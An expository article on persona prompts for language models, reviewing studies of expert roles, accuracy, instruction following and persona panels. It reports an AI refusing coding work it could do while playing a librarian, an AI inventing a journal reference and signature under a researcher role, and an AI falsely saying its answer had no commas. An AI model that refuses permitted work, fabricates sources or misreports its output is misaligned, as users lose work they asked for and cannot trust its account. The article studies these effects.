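# Persona role-play by language models as simulated collaborators

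## What a persona prompt is

A persona prompt is text that tells a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer as a described person or role. It can be as short as "You are a mathematician", an example from *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), or run to several paragraphs of biography, opinions and habits of speech. People use persona prompts to get specialist advice or criticism of a draft, and researchers use them to stand in for human respondents in surveys and focus groups. The technique requires no training of the model and hardly any technical skill, which probably explains much of its popularity. Its effect on the model is less obvious and depends on how models come to answer questions.

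### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. To produce a text such as an essay, a program repeatedly draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can get a different answer on a second try.

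The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set during training. In the first phase, pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its next-token predictions. The result is a base model. Predicting text well takes a great deal of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs some version of long multiplication. Similarly, to continue a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum well, a model needs some representation of who is talking, what they want and how they write.

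A base model may continue a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers can make it act as a crude assistant by formatting the input as a script. Shanahan and colleagues describe a script that starts with a preamble introducing a helpful AI, followed by sample dialogue and the user's text. The model then writes the AI's next line. Post-training, meaning all training after text prediction, makes that behaviour the default. Developers fine-tune the model on curated conversations, then apply reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored responses more probable. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe the result as a particular character, the "AI Assistant", that the model has learned to play. Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims at good values and safe conduct.

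Most deployed assistants also receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation, often out of the user's sight. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, gives the example "You are a Computer Science tutor", placed before a user's request to explain recursion. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that 64% of the prompts in a large collection from program code consisted of two messages, and that 96% of those paired a system message with a user message. Developers apparently treat the system message as fixed configuration and the user message as the part that changes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a chain of command in which the model provider's instructions outrank the deploying company's, and both outrank any persona an ordinary user sets up.

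A persona prompt is defined by its content. It often sits in the system prompt, which is defined by its position, but it can go elsewhere. Gemma-3-27B, for example, has no system role, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) puts its persona text at the top of the user's message and still calls it a persona prompt.

### The prompt as a condition

Suppose, to take a constructed example, that a hospital committee has drafted a guideline for sending patients home after a heart attack and wants feedback on it. Let x stand for the task, meaning the draft together with the request for comments. Let c stand for the persona prompt, say "You are a senior cardiologist", and y for the answer. The model samples its answer from

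P(y | c, x),

the probability of each possible answer given both the persona and the task. Without the persona it samples from P(y | x). The expression is shorthand for the token loop:

P(y | c, x) = P(y₁ | c, x) × P(y₂ | c, x, y₁) × P(y₃ | c, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The persona and the tokens already written both influence each new token of the answer. Once a reply has opened in a cardiologist's voice, it is more likely to continue in that voice. But a long conversation can extend or overwrite the brief description that started it, as Shanahan and colleagues point out.

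Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, use nearly the same formula but add θ for the model's weights. Including θ helps show that a persona prompt changes only the model's input and leaves the weights the same. In a new conversation without c, the model responds as the ordinary assistant again.

If the model has no search tool and no extra documents, everything in its answer comes from its weights, the draft guideline or the persona prompt. The prompt "You are a senior cardiologist" contains no facts about cardiology. *preface to simulacra and simulators* traces most of a chatbot's knowledge of the world to the predictive training of its base model. The persona prompt can at best make the model more likely to use some of that knowledge.

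The character traits that personas draw on also seem to form during pre-training. Researchers can find directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to these traits, and can steer the model by shifting its activity along them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions in OLMo-3 within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and they remained largely effective for steering the model after post-training.

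Li and colleagues distinguish a persona prompt from the persona itself, which they treat as a consistent set of tendencies across many answers. For a persona p, they define a score s_p(x, y), between 0 and 1, for how strongly answer y to question x expresses p. The expected expression of the persona under prompt c is the average of this score over the answers the model would give under c. This average may be high for one wording of a persona request and low for another, so asking for a persona does not guarantee that the model will express it.

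Lu and colleagues created 275 roles, from *gamer* to *oracle*, with five system prompts each, and asked three openly downloadable models 240 questions under each prompt. They then averaged the models' internal activity for each role. The roles differed most along a line from fantastical characters, such as *ghost* and *bard*, to sober ones, such as *consultant* and *reviewer*. The default Assistant sat near the sober end. The prompts therefore shifted the models' internal state, but in roles already close to the Assistant, the models typically still identified themselves as AI while offering the role's expertise, such as legal help for *lawyer*. A model prompted to act as a cardiologist is likely to respond similarly, as the usual Assistant focused on cardiology.

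### Characters, belief and knowledge

Shanahan and colleagues propose describing a chatbot as role-playing a character, such as a lawyer. People can then use words like "believes" and "wants" about the character without ascribing a human mind to the software. They refine this picture with terms from *Simulators*, a 2022 forum essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The model, generating text one token at a time, is a simulator, and the characters it produces are simulacra. At any moment the simulator maintains a distribution of characters who fit the text so far, and each new sentence narrows it.

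"Role play with large language models" uses the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A human player thinks of an object and keeps to it. A chatbot that only answers yes or no has not chosen an object, so if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different one that also fits all the earlier answers. The prompt "You are a senior cardiologist" is underspecified in the same way. It fits cautious and aggressive doctors, from rich and poor hospitals, so a second run of the same prompt may produce a different colleague.

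Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model, trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, that names France as champions. On their account, the model has no belief about football; it is playing someone well informed as of 2018, who would say France. Marks and colleagues similarly argue that attributing beliefs to the network is fraught, but that attributing them to the character is as sensible as attributing them to people in a story. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and defends "realism about characters", the view that the thing a user talks to has a mind, whether or not it is conscious. The dispute matters less for someone who wants advice on a guideline, because on all three views the confidence in the cardiologist's answer belongs to the character, which can be confident and wrong.

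On this view, a model can still keep its knowledge when it plays someone ignorant. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with fifteen historical figures and period types whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus. For example, a model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA. The researchers trained a simple classifier, a "truth probe", to separate true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, and checked whether its readings changed with the role. When Llama 3.3 70B was given a role in its system prompt, it answered as the character in every sampled reply to questions about name, birthplace and the like, but the internal change was small. Falsehoods that the character would have accepted lost less of their probe score than falsehoods the character would have rejected, but the model largely kept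 its own sorting of true and false. The researchers concede that the probe may partly track how likely a sentence is to occur rather than belief.

A persona can hide knowledge that the model has, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model (the "simulator") is at least as capable as all the characters it can play (its "simulacra") together. Their argument concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how well it holds after reinforcement learning. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is a later attempt to extend it to finished assistants.

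### Four practices that share a vocabulary

The word "persona" covers several practices. The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) uses it for both a role that the model takes on and a profile of the user. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) distinguish three practices by how a question about driving is worded in each. The question is "are you old enough to drive?" when the model answers *as* a 20-year-old American woman, "am I old enough to drive?" when it adapts *to* such a user, and "is a woman aged 20 in the United States old enough to drive?" when it makes a third-person forecast.

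Persona prompts, personalization and forecasts should all produce the same answer on a matter of fact, but there is no reason to expect the same feedback or opinions, because the described person has a different role in each. In a persona prompt, c in the formula describes whoever is answering. In personalization, c describes whoever is asking, so if the user is a cardiologist, the model should skip the basics and write for a specialist rather than as one. In a forecast, the described person is part of the task x ("What would a cardiologist object to in this draft?"), and the Assistant is still the one who answers.

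A prompt to play a person can be easy to confuse with a prompt to predict what that person would say. Among the survey prompts in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), one begins "You are a person from" a given country, and another asks the model to predict how a realistic adult living there would answer. When Wedgwood and colleagues compared the answers to such prompts with real survey data, the prediction prompts came closest for three of four models.

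Character training differs from all of these because it changes the model's weights, θ. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a method that starts with a constitution, a document that sets out the character. Researchers then generate pairs of better and worse answers, train the model to prefer the better ones, and finally train it on synthetic text in which the character reflects on itself. The trained model answers from P(y | x) with the new weights, so it shows the character without a persona prompt. Each character requires a training run and access to the weights, while a persona prompt needs only a few lines of input.

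### The persona as a colleague

Personas also differ in whom they stand for. A professional persona has an occupation or field of expertise and is naturally judged by the quality of its work. A cultural persona has a country, a culture or a set of values. Its answers are compared with the spread of answers in a population, because no single Ghanaian, for example, can represent all of Ghana. Chen and colleagues call both kinds "demographic" personas and note that they draw on statistical stereotypes in the model. A digital twin stands for one real individual. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), a system called Narriva writes a description of a person from their data and gives it to a model along with a question the data did not cover. This prompt does give the model new information, and the test is whether the real person would have answered the same way.

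Any persona becomes a simulated collaborator when somebody uses it to advise on, criticise or contribute to a piece of work, as a colleague would. Several personas that answer the same question form a panel.

This example returns to the hospital, and the model's answers are again constructed. In the draft, patients leave on aspirin and a second anti-clotting drug, see their family doctor within two weeks, and phone the ward if the chest pain returns. With no persona, the model asks who books the appointment and warns that returning chest pain needs an ambulance, not a call to the ward. As a senior cardiologist, it repeats the ambulance point and objects that the draft omits how long patients should take the second drug and has no advice for those who bleed easily. As a patient who moved from Ghana last year, it asks what happens to someone with no family doctor, whether the tablets cost money,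 and whether the leaflet comes in another language.

The committee would welcome all these comments, but it might have got them without a persona, by asking the model what was clinically missing and which patients the draft would fail. The remarks about the leaflet come from patterns in text about migrants and hospitals, whereas a real patient might have raised something that nobody has written down.

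The committee needs to know whether the persona added anything that a well-put question would not have, and whether a panel of personas adds more than consulting one model several times. It also needs to know how closely the simulated cardiologist and the simulated patient agree with real ones. If a paragraph of text can make a model answer like a careful doctor, whoever builds the assistant needs to know whether a paragraph can also make it honest and safe, and so replace alignment training.

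## Whether an expert persona brings expertise

When the hospital committee types "You are a senior cardiologist" above its draft guideline, it hopes for expertise, which covers at least four things. The first is correct facts, so any dose or duration in the answer should be right. The second is depth and priorities, so the danger of telling a patient with chest pain to ring the ward should come before a quibble about layout. The third is a usable form, such as corrected wording the committee can paste in, at the length it asked for. The fourth is an expert's manner, which the answer may show through its vocabulary, its assurance and phrases like "in my experience".

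Readers notice manner immediately, but checking the facts takes time or a real cardiologist, so they can easily take the manner as proof that the facts are right. Researchers have measured all four, though seldom in the same experiment, and the results for each differ considerably.

### Correct facts

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) raised early hopes for expert personas in *ExpertPrompting*. They had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph describing an ideal expert for each request and then answer as that expert. For "Describe the structure of an atom", the expert was a physicist with a deep understanding of subatomic particles. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the expert's answer in 48.5% of 500 comparisons and the ordinary answer in 23%. But the expert answers were longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and AI judges tend to favor longer answers.

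In any case, a judge's preference for an answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tests the same method on reasoning benchmarks with known answers. Accuracy rose by about 1% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles, 112 of them occupations, on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to medicine. Across four families of open models, no role significantly improved accuracy compared with using none. Accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher with roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, than with roles that didn't.

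Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise considerably if the best of their 162 roles could be picked for each question after seeing the answers. However, with 162 attempts at a question with four options, at least one is likely to be right. When they tried to choose the role in advance, using trained classifiers and other methods, most of their strategies did barely better than picking at random.

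In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested personas on harder questions. They used the 198 problems of GPQA Diamond, a test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with a PhD in the field score about 65%, and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Six models from OpenAI and Google answered every question 25 times under each prompt, which averages out much of the randomness in single answers. Some prompts described a "world-class expert" in the question's own field, in a neighbouring field or in an unrelated one. Others described a layperson, a young child, or a 4-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

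On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model, whether or not its field matched the questions. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by almost 10 points. With a dozen prompts and six models, a few such results will occur by chance, and Basil and colleagues treat this one as a quirk. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash did modestly better under five expert personas. None of the other five models improved significantly under any expert persona, and there were nine significant losses. Personas with little knowledge had a more predictable effect, with o4-mini doing worse on GPQA Diamond as a layperson, a child and a toddler.

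For the baseline in this experiment, Basil and colleagues kept a standard system prompt that calls the model "a very intelligent assistant", which may already have provided some of the benefit of an expert role, if there is any. The six models are also old by now.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for how a persona should affect accuracy before measuring its actual effect. Let M(p, T) be a model's accuracy on task T under persona p, and let ∅ stand for no persona.

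- **Advantage.** An expert in the task's field should do at least as well as no persona. The measure is Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T), which should be zero or more. Zero is acceptable because a model ought to be competent without a reminder.
- **Robustness.** Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should change nothing. The measure is the lowest Adv(p, T) among a set of irrelevant personas, and it should be zero.
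- **Fidelity.** More relevant expertise or education should mean better answers. The measure is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between the expected order of the personas and the observed one. It is 1 if the orders agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other.

In an invented example, a model solves 80% of algebra problems with no persona, 81% as an algebra expert, and 74% as Gustavo, the lowest-scoring of twelve names. Its advantage is +1 point (81 − 80) and its robustness is −6 points (74 − 80).

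One study tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B had the best record. With expert personas matched to each question, it improved on up to 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. When Gemma-2-27B played narrow specialists, it got worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

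Robustness to irrelevant persona details was poor. Adding a name or a favourite colour significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, mostly for the worse, and the largest drops were close to 30 points. The measure is harsh because the worst of twelve names will look bad partly by chance. Still, a user who names a simulated cardiologist "Victor" to make the exchange friendlier is taking a small risk for no gain in accuracy.

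Naming a profession helps very little on questions with a single right answer. On fidelity, each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 points, each step in specialisation by 0.8, and each step closer to the right field by 0.2. Going from an unrelated expert to a matching one takes two steps, so it adds about 0.4 points, the same tiny amount Zheng and colleagues found on other questions. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, even measured a drop on MMLU, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short expert one.

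### Depth at the expense of clarity

Multiple-choice tests cannot show whether an answer puts the important things first, so Xiao, Liu and colleagues used open questions in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026). The 1,140 questions cover 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Some are requests for advice, such as whether three days of chest pain on the stairs is a reason to worry, and others are requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

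GPT-4o mini answered each question in four ways: with no role, with a generic line such as "You are an expert economist", and with a longer role prompt that software chose from a library by each of two methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers on six five-point scales without being told which prompt had produced each one.

The overall averages were nearly the same, at 4.39 with no role and 4.38 with the better of the two selection methods. That method raised expertise depth from 3.64 to 3.92, but it lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01. The generic line also raised depth and lowered clarity, but by less.

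Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the question. The selected roles scored slightly higher than no role for advice (4.40 against 4.38) but lower for explanations (4.32 against 4.44). Structured warnings may help someone who asks about chest pain, but someone who wants to understand inflation mostly gets more jargon.

Some of the loss in clarity was intended, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the role prompts to encourage professional terminology. It is also unclear how much of the added depth was real, since the answers with selected roles were longer and more technical, and the only judge, an AI, may have scored those features as depth.

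### Real requests, with and without the role

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence. The researchers searched two public collections of real chatbot conversations, ShareGPT90K and WildChat, for users who had assigned the model a role and then asked it for a piece of work. They extracted the role and the task from each conversation, dropped tasks that depended on the role, and wrote each remaining request with and without the role. One user, for example, wanted a framework and Python code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. The version with the role adds "as a data scientist".

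They attached the same one to three constraints to both versions, each of which a program can check, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending on a set phrase. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, then played the user and continued each conversation for up to five exchanges. This produced about 1,340 pairs of conversations for each of eight models. The two conversations in a pair can diverge after the first answer, so the later turns reflect both the role's immediate effect and its effect on the course of the conversation.

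For each quality, a model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions about the task, based on the version without the role. The judge, again Qwen3.5-397B, applied the same checklist to both answers, and the share of "yes" became a score from 1 to 5. The checklists cover expert depth, domain correctness and "procedural fidelity", meaning that a plan, table or piece of code is complete enough to use. A non-fabrication score falls when an answer asserts specifics, such as citations or statistics, that nothing in the conversation supports. Nobody checked whether these specifics were true, so an answer with a low score may still be accurate.

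The table gives the share of prompts on which each model met every constraint, without and with the role, and the change in three of the checklist scores.

| Model | Constraints met | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | +0.99 | +0.69 | −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | +0.92 | +0.63 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | +0.98 | +0.63 | 0.00 |
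| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The Qwen models gained almost a point of depth, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained none and lost about a quarter of a point on both procedure and correctness. Ji and colleagues count Llama among seven models that gained depth, but its gain of 0.05 is not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so six of the eight models clearly gained depth.

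In the sepsis example, the answer without the role describes a generic prediction pipeline. The answer with the role includes a method for data in which septic patients are rare, and a warning that the standard treatment of aggressive fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2, and a committee would prefer the answer with the role.

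The gains are smaller when answers of similar length are compared, and their size also depends on the judge. Answers with a role tend to be longer, especially from the Qwen models. Among Qwen pairs of similar length, the depth gain falls from 0.97 to 0.46 and the procedural gain from 0.69 to 0.23. Ji and colleagues also had four models score the same 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B. The procedural gain was about half a point or more with every judge. The depth gain was 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge but only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8, and the judges' scores differed on whether the role helped or hurt correctness. Three human annotators scored 100 pairs blind, and their depth and procedure scores correlated with the main judge's at 0.82 to 0.89. So the improvement in usable form looks fairly solid, and the improvement in depth is probable on most models, but there is no dependable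 improvement in facts.

Usable form also includes doing what the user asked, and every model got worse at this when given a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Scores ranged from 75% to 89% without a role and from 52% to 60% with one. A program checked the responses, so a judge's taste could not have affected the scores, and adjusting for length made almost no difference. Scores fell most for constraints on the body of the text, such as required or forbidden words and word counts, and less for titles and section labels.

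In one of the cases, a user asked for a regular expression, a search pattern for text, that finds mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German, and wanted no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, a note on usage and a breakdown of the parts, and used four commas. It also said that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed.

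A loss this large from a phrase as short as "as a data scientist" is surprising, and the result deserves replication. If it holds, it matters most to people who feed answers into other software or into a form with a word limit. It matters less to a committee that only wants ideas and can ignore a few extra commas.

Giving a model an expert role probably does lead it to add slightly more unsupported specifics, a tendency that comes with writing more. The measured changes in non-fabrication run from −0.12 to +0.05 on a five-point scale, and among the Qwen models the decrease disappears after controlling for length. In side-by-side comparisons, available for six models, a judge favored the answer with the role on non-fabrication only 22% to 36% of the time. Ji and colleagues acknowledge in the body of their paper that the effect is slight and comes with longer answers, but their abstract presents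 it alongside the loss in instruction following as if the two were of similar weight.

Individual answers can still go badly wrong. One user asked for a detailed medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. With no role, the model refused because the images did not exist. As a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study, and in later turns it added a journal reference and the signature of a hospital department chief, neither of which had any basis in the conversation. The refusal scored 1 for depth and the study scored 5, so some of the average gain may come from the model attempting tasks it would otherwise refuse.

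Models seem to imitate an expert's manner more easily than an expert's judgement. On a scale of 0 to 100, seven of the eight models scored between 87 and 93 for matching the role's tone and vocabulary, but only between 68 and 80 for reflecting its perspective and judgement. The eighth, Llama, scored 76 and 47. The gap is only suggestive, because the human annotators agreed poorly with the judge about tone.

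### A role that limits the work

A persona can also make a model decline work it is able to do. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks with automatic tests, five times under each of four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the other three were short biographies of Maya, an engineer who likes structure; Ron, a minimalist from small start-ups; and Linnea, a research librarian. Linnea was the control. Her biography was as long as the engineers' but didn't mention engineering, code or turning down requests.

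As Linnea, Opus said it was not a programmer in 55 of 60 answers, and in 12 it wrote no code. One reply began, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." The average share of tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. Most of that fall came from the 12 answers without code, which scored zero; the other 48 averaged about 0.84. All 12 were responses to tasks that asked for a new program. When the user supplied code to repair or reorganise, Opus always wrote some code. Given the same biography, GPT-5.5 never denied being a programmer or declined a task in 59 usable answers, and it passed 0.95 of the tests.

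Salomon and colleagues decided how to count the behaviour only after noticing it, and their study covered only one librarian and two models. The difference between the models in tests passed is also not statistically significant if the sample is treated as twelve tasks rather than 480 answers. Still, 55 disclaimers against none is hard to attribute to chance. Basil and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Flash. When playing an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 trials per question, usually saying it lacked the expertise.

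The two engineer personas did not improve on the neutral prompt either, though 0.92 of the tests already passed, which left little room for improvement. The Ron persona shortened Opus's answers by 30%, but Ron's biography mentions that he usually writes shorter code than his teammates, so Opus may simply have been following that description.

If the hospital committee asks its simulated cardiologist about the leaflet's translation or the cost of tablets, some models may say less than the plain Assistant would, even if they don't refuse to answer.

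### Why a role changes the answer

The usual argument for expert prompts, as Basil and colleagues describe it, is that experts write more correct text than other people, so a prompt that makes the model continue like an expert should make it right more often. This is reasonable for a base model, but post-training has already pushed a finished assistant towards good answers, and the question itself usually reveals the field. If the association with expert text improved accuracy much, an expert persona from the matching field should clearly beat one from another field, but the difference is about 0.4 points. The harm from toddler and layperson personas is also consistent with this explanation, since a prompt can do much more to reduce the expertise of a model already trained to answer correctly than to increase it.

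A role may instead work as a request for effort. "As a data scientist" implies that the user wants professional work, so the model writes a longer, more detailed answer. The sepsis answer supports this reading because its most valuable addition, the warning about fluids and brain swelling, is medical and has little to do with data science. The reading is also supported by the fact that part of the gain in depth disappears when the answers are of similar length. If it is right, "be thorough, cover the exceptions and put the most serious problem first" might work as well as assigning a profession.

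Hu and colleagues propose that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, which would explain why their accuracy scores fell. This explanation fits less well with the results of Ji and colleagues, whose models all became worse at following explicit instructions when given a role. Ji and colleagues suggest a narrower explanation, that the professional habit of explaining and qualifying interferes with following a rule such as "no commas". This matches the regular-expression case and which constraints the models break, though it is still an inference from the outputs.

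Salomon and colleagues describe a persona as switching on a set of habits, which help or hurt depending on the task. This fits Ron's brevity, the analyst's explanations, the librarian's reluctance, and the gain in depth with a loss of clarity. But the account can fit almost any result after the fact, and nobody predicted that the librarian would decline to write the code on one model and write it on the other. Salomon and colleagues suggest that Opus may have had more role-play training, may give more priority to personas in the system prompt, or may lean more towards human-like behaviour, but say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

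### When the role carries information

Medical triage is the clearest case of a role changing the substance of an answer. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical language models on sorting patients into three groups: stay at home, see a regular doctor, or seek emergency care. The test used 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and 201 routine cases. The role was a single sentence, "You are a" followed by a job such as emergency physician or emergency nurse.

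These roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency patients but lowered it by around 10 points on the routine cases. Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that the role acts as a prior, an assumption in place before the model is given the case. An emergency physician mostly sees people who may be seriously ill, so a model in that role can favour "emergency" without having any more medical knowledge, which is helpful in a stroke unit but misleading in a family practice.

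The role helped there because it indicated where the patient was, which the case notes might not. Adjectives describing temperament were much less reliable. With some models, a "cautious" emergency physician sent more patients to emergency care than a "bold" one, and with others it sent fewer.

This gives a rough way to judge a persona in advance, by asking what information it adds to the task. "You are a senior cardiologist" adds almost nothing when the prompt already includes a guideline for heart attack patients. "You are the family doctor who sees these patients two weeks later" adds more, because that doctor may have only the discharge letter to go on, did not choose the drugs, and has to decide whether to continue them. A user's request to have a plan reviewed "as an experienced security engineer" also adds information, because it implies what to look for when the user has not specified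 it.

The gains that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found from tailored expert personas may have a similar source. They had a model read each question and name a suitable specialist, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, so the persona included an interpretation of the question. Their fixed expert personas, matched only to the question's general field, produced no significant gain overall.

Anything a role implies can also be stated in the task, as in "Check whether a family doctor who has only this letter could safely continue the treatment." Basil and colleagues sensibly recommend putting effort into task-specific instructions rather than expert personas, but no study in this section, including theirs, compared a persona with a plain instruction carrying the same information. Ji and colleagues also left out the tasks that depended on the role they used, where a role would probably help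 most. Until somebody compares personas with equivalent instructions, the plain instruction looks like the better default because it leaves less for the model to infer and doesn't prompt it to treat the work as someone else's job.

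## Panels of personas and the independence of their views

If one simulated cardiologist adds little to the plain Assistant, the hospital committee might still hope for more from a simulated panel of a cardiologist, a family doctor, a pharmacist, a ward nurse and a patient. Human committees benefit from such a mix because their members have read different things, met different patients and make different mistakes. Five personas on one model all draw on the same weights, and whether they can offer the same kind of benefit depends partly on how the panel works and partly on whether the committee wants a list of concerns or a single answer.

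### Several voices in one conversation

The simplest panel is a script that the model writes for itself. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, called their version Solo Performance Prompting. One prompt, with two worked examples, takes the model through these steps in a single long answer:

1. It lists the participants that the task needs, including a leader called "AI Assistant".
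2. The participants brainstorm, each offering what it knows.
3. The leader writes a draft.
4. The other participants criticise the draft.
5. The leader revises it, and steps 4 and 5 repeat until every participant is satisfied.

In one test, the model had to write a story that included the answers to ten trivia questions. For a question about the last song on the singer Jay Chou's second album, GPT-4 invented a "Jay Chou Fan", who named the song before the drafting began. The share of correct answers in GPT-4's stories rose from 77.0% with a plain prompt to 84.7% with personas. GPT-4 also improved from 57.7% to 68.3% on logic puzzles and from 75.4% to 79.0% on a word-guessing game. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B did not benefit. Llama 2 tended to list the participants and then stop, as if it were the user's turn to speak.

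The trivia result has a simpler possible explanation than the "cognitive synergy" among personas that Wang and colleagues credit. The fan's remark states a fact before the story starts, and an unnamed assistant told to answer the questions first could do the same. No baseline answered the questions first. The closest one wrote a plan before the story and scored 68.5%, worse than the plain prompt. A variant with only an "AI Assistant" and an "Expert" did worse than the tailored personas, but it also sometimes stopped before reaching an answer, so the difference in personas may not fully explain the gap. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear how much a persona improves knowledge of a particular field.

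A single script also makes the personas' contributions depend on one another. If y₁ is the cardiologist's contribution, the model draws the family doctor's from P(y₂ | c₂, x, y₁), which depends on y₁. An early mistake can therefore spread to all later contributions.

### Separate answers and a structured merge

Do, Duong and colleagues (2024) removed that dependence in *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models*. Their model names three experts, describes each in one sentence and answers the question separately as each of them. It then merges the answers in seven steps, based on a procedure for human meetings in which people write down their ideas before discussing them. The model lists the points that more than half of the experts share, lists the conflicts, settles them, and adds points that only one expert raised. Next it collects the resulting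 points and writes a combined answer. Last, it picks the best of the combined answer and the three originals, in case merging has made the answer worse.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave truthful answers 68.1% of the time with a plain prompt, 80.7% as a single generated expert and 89.4% with the three-expert method. Mistral 7B rose from 76.0% to 87.2%.

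Do and colleagues also applied the same merge to several answers from the model without personas. This brought ChatGPT to 78.4% on TruthfulQA, and Mistral to 81.7% when the samples also varied in temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The personas therefore added 11 points for ChatGPT and 5 for Mistral beyond repeated sampling, which is unusually direct evidence in their favour. The advantage nearly disappeared on a test that counts invented names in the text, where Mistral's error rate was 8.16% with three experts and 8.23% with merged samples at varied temperatures. TruthfulQA may suit expert roles especially well because it rewards scepticism about things laypeople commonly say.

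A panel can also run each persona in a separate conversation and use a program to average the answers or count votes. In a debate, the personas answer separately, then read one another's answers and may revise them, usually for two or three rounds before a vote. Researchers now use persona panels for serious estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), for instance, uses five security personas, from a malware analyst to a compliance officer, to judge cyber risks.

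### Wording, opinion and error

Suppose the committee asks its panel what percentage of heart attack patients will see their family doctor within two weeks. The answers can differ at three levels.

- **Wording.** The cardiologist writes "roughly three in five" and the nurse writes "about 60%, in my experience".
- **Opinion.** The cardiologist estimates 60% and the patient 40%, or they give the same figure but worry about different obstacles.
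- **Error.** Over many questions with known answers, the personas go wrong on different questions, or in opposite directions on the same one.

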